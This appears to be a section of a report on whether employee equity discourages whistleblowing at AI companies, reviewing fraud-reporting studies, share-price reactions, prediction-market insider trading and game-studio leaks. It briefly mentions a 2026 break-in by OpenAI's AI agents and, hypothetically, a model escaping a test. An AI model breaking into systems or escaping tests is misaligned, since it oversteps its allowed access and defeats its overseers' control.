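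In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 152 frauds that someone other than the company's management brought to light. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than any other group. At three-quarters of the companies they looked at, the average employee held less than $6,699 in options.

Dyck and colleagues also tested whether people with money at risk in a company were more likely to expose fraud there. They found no effect when they counted shareholders, analysts and auditors as having money at risk, or when they added employees at firms where the average holding was above $6,699. This is weak evidence against the idea that owning stock makes employees more likely to report fraud. It is also a poor test of whether owning stock discourages them from reporting it, because the employees were lumped together with three very different groups.

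### Experiments on stock and reporting

Experimenters can avoid most of these problems by assigning forms of pay at random. If one group is more willing to report, growth or company culture can't be the reason. But participants usually say what they would do in an imaginary situation, with no real money or job at risk.

Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, compared restricted stock, which the holder can't sell for a time, with unrestricted stock, both with and without a large financial reward for reporting. When a large reward was available, restricted stock made managers more likely to blow the whistle than unrestricted stock. Without a large reward, restricted stock could discourage them from reporting.

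Rose and colleagues thought that managers with unrestricted stock might keep quiet so they could sell before the bad news got out. Managers with restricted stock can't sell, so if they report, they must hold their shares while the price falls, and they may want a reward to make up for the loss. This partly supports the employers' case, which relies on staff being unable to sell before a fraud comes to light. But it also suggests that restricting people's shares can discourage them from reporting unless someone pays them to do it.

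*How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a 2020 draft by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, tested how the terms of stock options affect willingness to report wrongdoing. The 211 participants had all received options from a current or former employer, and most were managers or executives. Each read about a department manager who discovers that the division head is disguising ordinary expenses as investments, which inflates the company's earnings. Options make up about 80% of the manager's yearly pay.

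The researchers varied two details at random. The first quarter of the options would vest either the next day or in four years. The stock was trading at $30, and the options let the manager buy it for either $20, which made them valuable, or $40, which made them worthless if used immediately. Participants then rated how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

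| When the first options vest | Average rating, fixed price $20 | Average rating, fixed price $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Next day | 6.04 | 5.45 |
| In four years | 5.49 | 5.80 |

People who were about to receive valuable options were the most willing to report, the opposite of what we would expect if equity kept people quiet. Scheetz and colleagues explain this with a psychological theory about concrete and abstract thinking. On their account, someone who stands to receive money soon sees clearly that the fraud threatens it, while someone whose options are distant and worthless can think about right and wrong.

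The evidence for this pattern is thin. The researchers reported that chance alone would produce an interaction this strong in the direction they predicted 3.4% of the time. Under the more usual test, which allows for an effect in either direction, the figure is 6.8%, above the customary limit of 5%. The two details together accounted for less than 2% of the variation in people's answers. Work experience predicted the answers better, and more experienced participants were more willing to report.

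Scheetz and colleagues also surveyed 216 salaried employees about reporting without giving them the option terms. This group averaged 5.85, compared with 5.69 for the option group, a difference that was not statistically significant. They took this as support for Sloan's doubts. But 57% of the comparison group had held stock options at some point. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. The results are compatible with the option group scoring anywhere from 0.45 points lower than the comparison group to 0.13 points higher, and 0.45 is about as large as most of the gaps in the table.

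Nearly everyone gave high ratings, which is a reason to doubt them. If most employees who discovered a fraud really reported it, far more than 10% of the firms studied by Call and colleagues would have had a whistleblower. Using an anonymous hotline inside the company is also much easier than going to a regulator or a newspaper.

In a follow-up question, 65% of the participants whose options were about to vest said they would sell their stock after discovering the accounting problem. Most participants knew that this was insider trading. The employers' argument for ownership fails for people who would sell so quickly.

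In a later study, *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022), the same three researchers found that whistleblowing tended to increase when stock took longer to vest at publicly traded companies, but when it vested sooner at private ones. If that holds for AI companies, shortening the vesting period would encourage reporting at OpenAI, which is private, but might discourage it at Anthropic, whose shares now trade on the Nasdaq. That is a lot to conclude from one study, and the reason for the difference isn't obvious.

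### Whether employee owners prevent misconduct

Several newer studies test whether misconduct is rarer at companies whose staff own stock, but they don't count whistleblowers. A company could appear to have few frauds because its employees report them, because managers know that employees are watching, or because the fraud stays hidden.

Studies of stock options mostly found harm. *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes research by Holderness and colleagues, who examined 9,508 yearly observations of companies from 2004 to 2016. When ordinary staff held more options, companies manipulated their earnings more, mainly through business decisions such as overproducing goods or offering customers overly easy credit. The link was stronger at firms with fewer employees, where each person has more influence on the share price, and weaker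 at firms with more independent boards. The researchers couldn't tell whether staff or executives had started the manipulation.

*Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality* (Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues, 2022) used unusually detailed pay records for the people who prepare company accounts. Firms that paid their accountants well tended to publish better financial reports, but the reports were worse when more of that pay depended on results, through cash bonuses or equity. Armstrong told Murray (2023), in *Why Do Companies Cook the Books?*, that he doubted junior accountants would start misreporting but thought they might "turn a blind eye to it".

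Studies of broad share ownership are more encouraging. Birkhead (2024), in *Keeping them honest?*, found that managers at large American companies manipulated earnings less when employees generally owned shares. Adwan, Alhaj-Ismail and Jelic (2022), in *Non-executive employee ownership and financial reporting quality*, found better financial reporting at companies with this kind of ownership in eleven European countries. In China, Wu, Cao and Zhang (2023), in *Do non-executive employees matter in curbing corporate financial fraud?*, compared companies before and after they introduced share plans with companies that had not yet introduced them. Fraud fell after the plans began, because of the shares held by ordinary staff rather than those held by executives.

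Companies choose whether to share ownership, so well-run firms may do it more often. Still, there is good reason to think shares and options might have different effects. Suppose a fraud has raised a company's share price from $20 to $30. Exposing it now would return the price to $20, while a scandal in three years would push it down to $5. Someone with 1,000 shares would lose $10,000 if the fraud were exposed now and $25,000 if it came out later, so they may prefer to end it early. Someone with options to buy 1,000 shares at $20 would lose the same $10,000 gain either way, so they can't lose any more by waiting and might manage to sell before the scandal.

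The earlier condition for exposing a fraud, *d*₁ < *h* × *p* × *d*₂, leads to the same conclusion. Early and late exposure would both wipe out the value of these options, so the condition becomes 1 < *h* × *p*. The product of two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the option holder never gains financially by reporting.

This matters less for Anthropic's early employees, because their options have such a low fixed price that they behave almost exactly like shares. A 5% fall from the listing price would reduce the average gain by only 5.2%. A recent employee whose options were priced close to the market would be in the same position as the option holder above.

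### How far the findings apply to AI companies

AI staff own far more stock than the employees in these studies. Birkhead cites earlier research in which the average employee's stake was about $27,000 and the average manager's about $2.2 million. Outside estimates suggest that the median Anthropic employee holds roughly $10 million, which would be about 370 times the average employee's stake in that research and more than four times the average manager's. A 5% fall in the share price would cost someone with that much stock $500,000.

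The objection that nobody would stay silent for a few thousand dollars therefore doesn't apply to AI companies, which makes the central claim of Call and colleagues more plausible there than at the firms they studied. But the effect may not keep growing in proportion to the money, since someone with $10 million may care less about the next $500,000 than a clerk cares about $3,700. Large holdings may also reduce misconduct itself. *Nonlinear Effect of Employee Ownership on Organizational Financial Misdeeds*, a study of 388 investment firms, found that employee ownership reduced misconduct only at medium to high levels.

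The research mostly concerns the share price and leaves out forfeiture, which is usually the larger cost for the insider. Participants in the experiment by Scheetz and colleagues did not have to imagine an employer threatening to cancel their vested equity or exclude them from a tender offer. Even if stock had no effect on reporting at ordinary companies, it could still keep people quiet at a private AI company that controls when they can sell.

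Perhaps the biggest difference is that a danger at an AI company may be legal and profitable. Van Loo (2026) points out that American whistleblower protection is strongest when employees help shareholders, for instance by reporting securities fraud. Employees who object to profitable pollution or to the manipulation of consumers may seem to be attacking shareholders. An engineer who warns that a popular model is unsafe is in a similar position.

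The encouraging results on employee ownership may not apply to harms that nobody is likely to trace to the company, since shareholders gain little by exposing them. The experiment by Rose and colleagues also gives reason for doubt, because restricted stock helped only when a large reward was available, and the stock market regulator can't pay an award for reporting something that breaks no law.

Some evidence concerns dangers other than fraud. Palis and Kruse (2024) report preliminary findings that workplaces with employee share plans tend to have fewer safety incidents. Employees who own shares may take more care, or they may leave minor injuries out of the records. Either way, the finding may not apply to AI companies, because factory workers who take care are protecting themselves and the people beside them, while a dangerous AI model might harm strangers.

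AI insiders may have stronger moral reasons to speak up than an accountant who finds fake revenue. Someone who believes a model could kill millions of people might give up $10 million to prevent it, but these studies don't show how many would.

### Data that would settle the question

A good study would need records of how much equity each employee at several AI companies held, how much of it had vested, when they could next sell and whether they had raised a concern. It would have to include internal reports as well as public ones, since most whistleblowers first report concerns inside the company. Researchers would also need to ask staff confidentially whether they had seen anything worth reporting, to distinguish employees who kept quiet from those who had nothing to report.

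Share sales offer a natural experiment. OpenAI's two-year holding rule allowed some employees to sell in October 2025 but not colleagues who had joined a few weeks later. The two groups should have been similar in most other ways. If holding equity discourages employees from speaking up, those who sold should have raised more concerns in the following months. At Anthropic, researchers could compare the weeks before and after each date on which staff may sell more shares, as long as they accounted for other news at the time.

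Public whistleblowing is so rare that a single company would barely have enough employees for a study. Suppose 1% of employees who can't sell their shares speak out publicly in a year, compared with 2% of those who can. Researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The total of 4,600 is most of Anthropic's staff. Internal reports are probably more common. If 10% of one group and 15% of the other raised a concern internally, about 700 people in each group would be enough.

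An experiment on AI staff could separate the effect of owning shares from the effect of the company's control over those shares. Researchers would describe the same dangerous release to everyone, but randomly vary whether it was illegal, whether the company could cancel vested shares, and whether a share sale was two months away. AIWI and Coventry University could add this question to their survey. If staff were less willing to report the release only when the company could cancel their shares or block a sale, companies could remove the deterrent by giving up those powers and still pay in equity. If large holdings discouraged reporting even when the shares were safe and easy to sell, changing the contracts would not be enough.

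## Do leaks and warnings lower a company's value?

An insider who escapes punishment loses money on their shares only if the disclosure lowers the share price. Accusations of fraud usually lower it, though often by less than people might expect. Warnings that an AI model is dangerous may not, because investors also learn from them how capable the model is. An insider can also make money by leaking good news or betting on secret information.

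### How share prices react to accusations of fraud

In *Whistle-Blowing*, Bowen, Call and Rajgopal (2010) present what they call the first systematic evidence on companies whose employees accused them of financial misdeeds. For accusations that became public, they measured the change in the company's share price over five days and subtracted the change in the whole market. If a company's shares fell 4% while the market fell 1.2%, for example, the market-adjusted fall was 2.8%.

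That was also the average fall in their sample. Accusations of manipulated earnings led to a larger average fall of 7.3%. The accused companies were also more likely to correct their accounts and face shareholder lawsuits later, so some of the cost came after the five days.

These falls don't measure harm done by the whistleblower, because if an accusation is true, the shares were overpriced and the whistleblower only brought the correction forward. Accusations that reach the press are also probably more serious than the average complaint to a manager, so a typical internal report should have a much smaller effect on the price, if any.

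Investors seem to value whistleblowing in general. *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Whistleblower Provisions* (Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman, 2015) examined 21 events connected with new US rules on whistleblowing to the stock market regulator. US companies' shares did significantly better around those events than shares of foreign companies that the rules didn't cover, which suggests investors expected the rules to help the average US company more than they hurt it. Shareholders who support whistleblowing in principle can still lose money when a whistleblower accuses a company whose shares they own.

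### The price term in the insider's sum

For equity worth *E*, the price term in the insider's sum is (1 − *q*)*dE*, where *d* is the fractional fall in price and *q* is the chance of forfeiture. An insider with $2 million in equity and no risk of forfeiture would lose $56,000 from a 2.8% fall. If the chance of forfeiture were only 2.7%, the expected loss from forfeiture would equal the expected loss from the price fall, at about $54,500 each.

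| Fall in share price | Loss on $2 million if the insider keeps the shares | Chance of forfeiture at which the two terms are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% (average public accusation) | $56,000 | 2.7% |
| 7.3% (accusation of manipulated earnings) | $146,000 | 6.8% |
| 30% (hypothetical collapse) | $600,000 | 23.1% |

An insider who sees a one in ten chance of forfeiting their equity therefore still has more reason to worry about that than about a fall in the company's value, unless the disclosure is likely to cause a collapse.

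But colleagues lose money too. A 2.8% fall from the listing price would cost Anthropic's staff about $6.5 billion in total, and the median employee about $280,000.

Suppose an insider has 20 close colleagues who each own $10 million in shares. If the share price fell 2.8%, together they would lose $5.6 million. If the insider would pay five cents to spare a colleague a loss of one dollar, this would add $280,000 to the cost of speaking, five times the $56,000 the insider would lose on their own $2 million in shares. The prospect of a modest fall in price could therefore keep someone quiet even if they hardly care about their own shares. Speaking anonymously would protect them from their colleagues' anger, but they could still feel guilty.

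Colleagues can blame an insider for a fall in the share price only if they can see that the disclosure caused it. On 24 November 2026 Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 13%, and nobody could immediately explain why, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). If a share typically moves 4% in a day, random movements over five days would typically add up to about 9%, more than three times the average fall of 2.8% that Bowen and colleagues found. Researchers would need about 40 disclosures before an average fall of that size was twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. No AI company has had that many public whistleblowers while its shares traded on an exchange.

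### What happened after disclosures at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI was private in 2024, so it had no daily share price to react to the story about its exit agreements, the open letter or the SEC complaint. Before those disclosures, a sale of staff shares valued the company at about $86 billion. In October 2024, three months after the complaint became public, investors valued it at $157 billion.

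The disclosures may still have lowered OpenAI's value. If they lowered it by 2.8%, investors would otherwise have valued the company at about $161.5 billion, and no outsider could have noticed the difference. But the disclosures gave investors little reason to pay less. Harsh exit contracts don't reduce demand for ChatGPT, OpenAI could change them cheaply, and the open letter contained few specific allegations.

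The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's AI agents was more alarming but had no obvious effect either. OpenAI's valuation rose by nearly half between August and November. When a company's value grows that fast, even a large loss from bad news would be hard to see.

Anthropic provided an unusual natural test in March 2026, when it accidentally exposed a draft blog post about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos. Particle.news' *Leak of Anthropic Draft on ‘Claude Mythos’ Hits Cybersecurity Stocks* reports that human error made nearly 3,000 files accessible. No insider chose to leak them, as the headline of Edwards (2026), *Anthropic accidentally leaked details of a new AI model*, shows. According to Fortune (2026), the draft called the model expensive to run and not ready for general release. Anthropic planned to release it first to a small group of users and wanted to act with "extra caution" because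 the model might help attackers break into computer systems.

Other companies lost value instead. ShareCompare (2026) reported that by mid-afternoon in London on 27 March, shares in the security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler had fallen 5.4% to 5.6%, and shares in Tenable had fallen 8.3%. Particle.news put the total loss at about $14.5 billion. Investors presumably feared that AI would do work that these companies sell. However, the bank Berenberg expected only incremental improvements and pointed out that Claude could already help find security flaws.

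Anthropic's own value rose after the leak. Its funding round in May valued it at $965 billion, and its listing price in November implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Revenue was growing extremely fast, so the leak may not have contributed to the rise. But an employee who had leaked the draft on purpose would probably not have cost colleagues any money, and might have helped them by impressing investors.

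The market would probably have reacted much the same way to an official announcement, because investors were responding to what the model could do. When Anthropic later disclosed how good Claude Mythos Preview was at finding software vulnerabilities, security and software shares fell again, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*.

The share prices of an AI company's corporate owners aren't a useful measure either. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Google owns about 14% of Anthropic and Amazon nearly 15%. If a disclosure had cut a $965 billion valuation by 2.8%, the holder of a 14% stake would have lost about $3.8 billion. That is too little to notice among the daily changes in the market value of a company worth trillions.

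### Danger, fraud and disappointing products

A disclosure lowers the share price if it makes investors expect lower or riskier profits. The effect therefore depends heavily on what the insider reveals.

| What the insider reveals | What investors learn | Likely effect on the price |
|---|---|---|
| The company invented some of its revenue | Past profits were lower than it reported | Fall |
| A new model is weaker than the company promised | Future sales may disappoint | Fall |
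| A product harms its users | Lawsuits and lost customers are more likely | Fall, if investors can trace the harm to the product |
| A model can do something dangerous | The model is powerful, but governments may restrict it | Unclear, possibly a rise |

Suppose an insider warns that a new model can plan cyberattacks. Investors conclude that the model must also be very good at ordinary programming, and raise their estimate of the company's value by 4%. They also see an extra 5% chance of a new law that would halve that value. The company's value rises by about 1.4%, and an insider with $2 million in shares gains $28,000. If the extra chance of the law is 10%, the company's value instead falls by about 1.2%.

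Anthropic has in effect tested how investors respond to warnings of danger by publishing many of its own. Its October filing contained 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also said its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated Press, 2026).

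Investors still bought shares in Anthropic's IPO ten weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that the company was gambling with people's lives. Anthropic charged $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The price might have been higher without the warnings, and most investors had heard them before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also thinks the filing plays down the danger, because it mentions threats to humanity's survival only briefly and mostly treats the problem of making AI do what people intend as an ordinary business risk. If he is right, Anthropic may have thought that blunter language would put investors off.

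Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve itself. Coxon warned of this same race. An insider who revealed that Anthropic was close to self-improving AI might alarm safety researchers but please shareholders.

Some disclosures reveal both danger and dishonesty. If an insider showed that a company had never run a safety test it had advertised, investors would learn that its model might be dangerous and that its managers couldn't be trusted. Customers who had chosen the company because it seemed careful might leave. Such a disclosure could hurt Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic has built so much of its reputation on safety.

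The share price is therefore a poor explanation for why employees who believe that AI could be dangerous but profitable stay silent. It could still discourage employees from speaking up if they know that a product doesn't work or that managers have lied about it.

### Leaking and trading for profit

Good news raises the share price, so an insider may also be tempted to leak it. If news of a successful training run raised the price by 5%, someone with $2 million in shares would gain $100,000 on paper. At a private company, such a leak would help the insider most just before a tender offer, though only if it persuaded the buyers to pay more. But employees can't easily tell reporters that a model is better than the public thinks without also telling rivals what is possible.

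An insider can make much more by trading on the same secret, because they choose how much to bet. They don't need to own shares in their employer, and they can profit from bad news as easily as from good. An Anthropic employee who knew about the Mythos draft in March could have bet against security companies. A $1 million bet against Tenable would have made $83,000 when its share price fell 8.3%. In 2024 an American jury found a drug company employee liable for insider trading because he had used his employer's secrets to buy options in a different company.

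Prediction markets like Polymarket let users bet directly on a secret, such as whether a company will launch a product by a certain date. Users buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if the event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 20 cents, an employee who knows the launch will happen can turn $50,000 into $250,000. If they held $2 million in shares, the share price would have to rise 10% for them to make the same $200,000 profit.

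OpenAI has fired an employee for betting on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told staff that the person had used confidential information, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes *Wired*. The company has not named the employee or described the bets.

Other insiders may have placed bets too. The financial data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider bets on OpenAI events since March 2023, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486, according to Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets*. Unusual Whales looked for signs such as new accounts and unusually large bets. These don't prove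 that an employee was betting, since a contractor, a friend or a lucky outsider could leave the same pattern. One insider could also have used several accounts, so the 60 accounts may belong to fewer than 60 people.

In May 2026 prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer since 2014, over bets that allegedly made him more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. They allege that he used unpublished Google data to bet on the most searched-for people of 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. Those search rankings are unrelated to AI or safety, but if the allegations are true, an engineer can earn a large sum from information that looks trivial.

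Equity should discourage such bets, because an employee who gets caught can lose unvested shares. A 10% chance of losing $2 million in shares would offset a $200,000 profit, even before counting the risk of prison or damage to the employee's career. Employees who bet anyway may have little equity or think nobody will trace an anonymous account.

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that prediction markets have courted people with inside information, arguing that they make the odds more accurate. A large bet can reveal that a launch is near, but a regulator won't learn from it that the company skipped a safety test, and the person who placed it has a reason to hide the evidence until the contract pays out. Insider betting also gives companies a good reason to watch staff more closely, which could help them identify whistleblowers.

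### What a stock market listing changes

While Anthropic was private, it decided when staff could sell their shares. Since it listed, the published lock-up timetable has mostly determined this instead. Once the lock-up ends, Anthropic can no longer punish a critic by excluding them from a share sale, though it can still dismiss them and cancel their unvested shares.

A listing also creates a legal problem for anyone who knows something serious. American law generally forbids employees to sell shares on the basis of important information that the public doesn't have. Suppose an engineer learns of a serious flaw a few weeks before staff are next allowed to sell. If the engineer makes it public before selling, they can sell only at the lower price. If they sell before speaking, they avoid the fall but may have committed a crime. They could also stay silent and keep the shares, which is lawful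 for most employees, but the shares could lose value if somebody else reveals the flaw.

A listed company also has to tell investors about important risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. A safety concern can therefore become evidence of a securities violation. If the prospectus says that a security breach might happen, an employee who knows that one already has can argue that the prospectus is misleading. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, on similar grounds over a privacy flaw that the company had not disclosed.

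Long risk sections in company filings can weaken the effect of an employee's warning on the share price. An employee who says that powerful AI might escape human control will hardly surprise investors who have read the same warning in Anthropic's filing. The statement should barely move the price, and a shareholder would struggle to base a lawsuit on it. Specific facts matter more, such as the date a model escaped a test and the names of the managers who knew.

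Possible lawsuits give insiders new people to talk to. Shareholders' lawyers look for former employees who can describe what managers knew. Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, also look for evidence that a company has exaggerated its success. Both can pay for investigations, but neither necessarily cares about the danger to the public. An insider who secretly helps a short seller for payment risks a charge of insider trading.

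At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 2.8% fall in the share price would cost shareholders $42 billion. Shareholders who sue usually recover only a small part of such losses, but even 1% would be $420 million. The company's shareholders, including staff, eventually bear the cost of that payment, so colleagues might lose money twice, first when the price falls and again when the company settles the claim.

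Investors have less power over Anthropic's managers than these sums suggest. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders who dislike what a whistleblower reveals can sell their shares or sue, but they can't vote the founders out. The company must also balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its work affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. An employee who reports a danger can therefore argue that they are serving the company's legal purpose, even if the share price falls.

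OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Its staff may feel the most pressure to stay quiet in the months before the listing, when a scandal could delay it as well as lower the share price.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Anthropic listed during a bad period for technology shares. Stan reports that major American indexes fell to seven-month lows on Anthropic's first day of trading. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* that the company's shares fell as low as $75.61 on 24 November before closing at $81.91. That low was about 34% below $115, their highest price in the first few days of trading.

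When the share price falls, equity does less to deter insiders from disclosing because they have less to lose. An insider whose shares were worth $2 million at $115 a share had about $1.3 million at the low. With a 10% chance of forfeiting all of it, the insider's expected loss fell from $200,000 to about $132,000.

The fall affected recent hires with options most. Someone with options to buy shares at $83 would have gained nothing by exercising them when the price was $81.91. An early employee with options at $2.91 would still have gained $79 a share. Recent hires might therefore have found it easier to speak out than senior staff, who probably knew more.

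But a fall in AI shares also makes it harder to find another job. Suppose an engineer earns $557,000 a year and puts the chance of dismissal at 10%. If falling share prices lengthen a job search from six months to a year, the expected loss of pay rises by about $28,000. That is less than the $68,000 drop in the forfeiture term, so the expected cost of speaking still falls. The result could easily be different for someone who has a mortgage and all their savings in the company's shares, or for someone on a work visa.

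Falling share prices also make people want to sell as soon as they can. Pau describes in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* how employees of Cerebras, an AI chip company that had listed about six months earlier, lost money if they kept their shares. An Anthropic employee who expects the same has even more reason than usual to stay quiet until the next date they are allowed to sell.

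The effect may also be brief. By 4 December Anthropic's shares were trading above the $83 offer price again, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. When prices stay low for longer, companies often give staff new grants to retain them. A $1 million grant buys about 12,000 shares at $83 but 20,000 at $50, so if the price recovers, the employee has more unvested equity to lose than before the fall.

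## How AI companies compare with game studios and other technology firms

Nobody counts leaks by industry, so any comparison has to rest on known cases, which suggest that access and demand matter more than equity. If equity keeps insiders quiet, industries that pay less of it should leak more. Game studios seem to fit, because they pay mostly in cash and footage of their unfinished games often reaches the internet, but outside intruders caused the biggest of those leaks. Staff at Meta also leak a lot, although the company pays generously in stock.

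### Pay and contractors in each industry

About half of a median Anthropic engineer's pay is equity, and the proportion at Meta is probably similar. Meta recorded $16.7 billion in stock-based pay for 2024, or about $225,000 for each of its roughly 74,000 employees. Its median employee earned about $417,000 in total that year. An average and a median aren't strictly comparable, but stock is clearly a large part of a typical package. The main difference is that Meta's staff can sell their shares on the stock market soon after the shares vest.

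Game studios publish much less about pay. Take-Two Interactive, which owns the Grand Theft Auto developer Rockstar Games, gave employees $92 million in stock awards in the quarter to June 2022, according to InvestorPlace's *What Is Going On With Take-Two (TTWO) Stock Today?* It had about 11,000 employees, so the awards averaged around $33,000 per person per year if other quarters were similar, about a seventh of Meta's figure. An ordinary developer probably got less, because stock awards tend to go to executives and senior staff.

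Many studios also pay a bonus when a game comes out. A developer dismissed shortly before launch can lose it, much as a dismissed AI engineer loses unvested shares. Developers with little equity can therefore still have deferred pay at risk, especially in the last year of a project, when fans most want to see the game.

Contractors in all of these industries normally get no equity. Game studios use many of them as testers, and Activision Blizzard gave about 1,100 temporary testers permanent jobs in 2022. Large technology firms use them to moderate posts and check the output of their products. In 2019 a contractor in Ireland told *The Guardian* that he and others listened to private recordings made by Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and Apple suspended the programme. AI companies pay outside firms to write and grade training data. In 2025 *Business Insider* found that one such firm, Scale AI,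 had left thousands of pages about its clients' projects in online documents that anyone with the link could open, so the information could get out without a deliberate leak.

### Intruders and the largest game leaks

In September 2022 a hacker published 90 clips from the development of Grand Theft Auto VI. In *Leak of ‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ hits the internet*, Schreier and D'Anastasio (2022) called it Take-Two's most anticipated game. According to InvestorPlace, the hacker got in through an employee's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. Rockstar had suffered a network intrusion, and Snopes debunked a rumour that the company had blamed a former employee. A British court later found that Arion Kurtaj, a teenager in a hacking group, was responsible, and a judge ordered him detained indefinitely in a secure hospital.

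In December 2023, a criminal group called Rhysida broke into Insomniac Games, a studio owned by Sony, and demanded about $2 million in bitcoin. It then published more than 1.3 million files, including an unfinished Wolverine game and copies of employees' passports.

Hackers threatened Rockstar again in April 2026 but published nothing substantial about the new game. That August, somebody using the name CyberLeek began posting footage. tbreak (2026) reported that the leaker seemed to have a working copy and marked every clip with a cryptocurrency advertisement. When DeFelice wrote *Rockstar Won’t Delay GTA 6 Gameplay Reveal After Leaks*, Rockstar had not identified the leaker. CyberLeek may have been an intruder, an insider or someone who got the copy from one.

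CyberLeek demanded an end to digital pre-orders and a public apology from Rockstar, among other things, but also found a way to make money. GosuGamers' *Leaker Cyberleek reportedly cashes out US$268,000 ahead of GTA VI Extended Look* says a forum member traced about $268,000 in withdrawn transaction fees from the cryptocurrency. If that is right, a leaker can earn several years of a developer's salary from fans' curiosity without finding a buyer for the secret. The same opportunity could tempt a Rockstar employee, and $33,000 a year in stock would do little to offset that temptation.

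We can't infer from the 2022 and 2023 leaks whether more equity would have kept developers quiet, because the leaks came from intruders, who had no unvested shares or jobs at the studios to lose. More equity might at most have led developers to protect their passwords more carefully.

### Rockstar's dismissals in 2025

The best-known accusation of leaking by game staff is still in dispute. On 30 October 2025 Rockstar dismissed 34 employees in the United Kingdom and Canada for gross misconduct, saying they had shared confidential information on Discord, a chat service. The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain says Rockstar targeted them for organising a union. The union represents 23 of them in a claim before an employment tribunal in Glasgow, according to Gamereactor's *While the judge deliberates, 1,600 Rockstar staff are voting on a union* (2026).

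Rockstar's case depends on who could read the messages. The company says staff discussed features of unannounced games in a channel whose members included a games journalist, employees of competitors and dozens of anonymous people, as VGC's *Judge denies request from fired Rockstar employees to be paid* reports. Rockstar's law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), calls the channel "a non-private social platform" and says the information concerned Grand Theft Auto VI. The union says labour law protected any communication with outsiders. It also accuses Rockstar of spying on workers in a union Discord, according to VGC's *Rockstar’s ‘union busting’ tribunal comes to an end, pending verdict* (2026).

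Each side has won a preliminary ruling. In January 2026 a judge refused to put 29 of the former employees back on the payroll while the case continued. She accepted that telling outsiders confidential information is a leak even if it doesn't spread widely, according to Bang Premier's *GTA VI*. But she found no evidence that the posts had harmed Rockstar, GamesRadar+ reports. In June the tribunal let the union pursue claims of blacklisting, which means compiling information about union activists to discriminate against them. The union, IWGB Game Workers, announced that ruling in *Rockstar suffers legal setback as judge rules against studio in union-busting dispute* (2026).

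The hearing ended on 18 November 2026, the day before the game's launch, and the judge gave no date for her verdict. Eight days later, Rockstar's British staff voted 75% to 25% against recognising the union, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Gamereactor's *Rockstar UK staff reject union recognition in landslide ballot* (2026). The vote doesn't settle whether the dismissals were lawful, since staff can oppose a union for unrelated reasons.

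If the tribunal finds for Rockstar, the case will be an example of staff with modest equity sharing secrets, though discussing work with colleagues and union supporters is much more like the gossip between AI companies than like publishing a game. If it finds for the union, that will mean the secrecy rule was not the real reason for the dismissals. The dismissed staff have waited more than a year for a decision, and the harm to their careers is probably far larger than any loss on shares.

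### How Take-Two's shares reacted

Take-Two is listed on the stock market, so its leaks are easier to price than those at a private AI company.

| Event | Who disclosed the news | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Footage published, September 2022 | Intruder | Shares fell 3%, then rebounded |
| Delay to Grand Theft Auto VI, late 2025 | Rockstar | Value fell by $3.75 billion |
| Ransom threat, April 2026 | Intruders | Shares rose 2.5% |
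| Footage published, August 2026 | Unknown | Shares fell 6.7%, then regained about a quarter of the loss |

The 2022 figures come from Sherwood News' *Take-Two suffers one of the biggest leaks in video-game history* (2022). Noorali (2026) suggested in *Take-Two stock jumps 2.5%* that the April rise reflected relief that the hackers had so little to show. Washington (2026) reported in *Take-Two stock price takes major hit post GTA 6 leaks* that the stock fell in August from $248.13 to $231.60, a loss of just over $3 billion, and partly recovered to $236.05 by 20 August.

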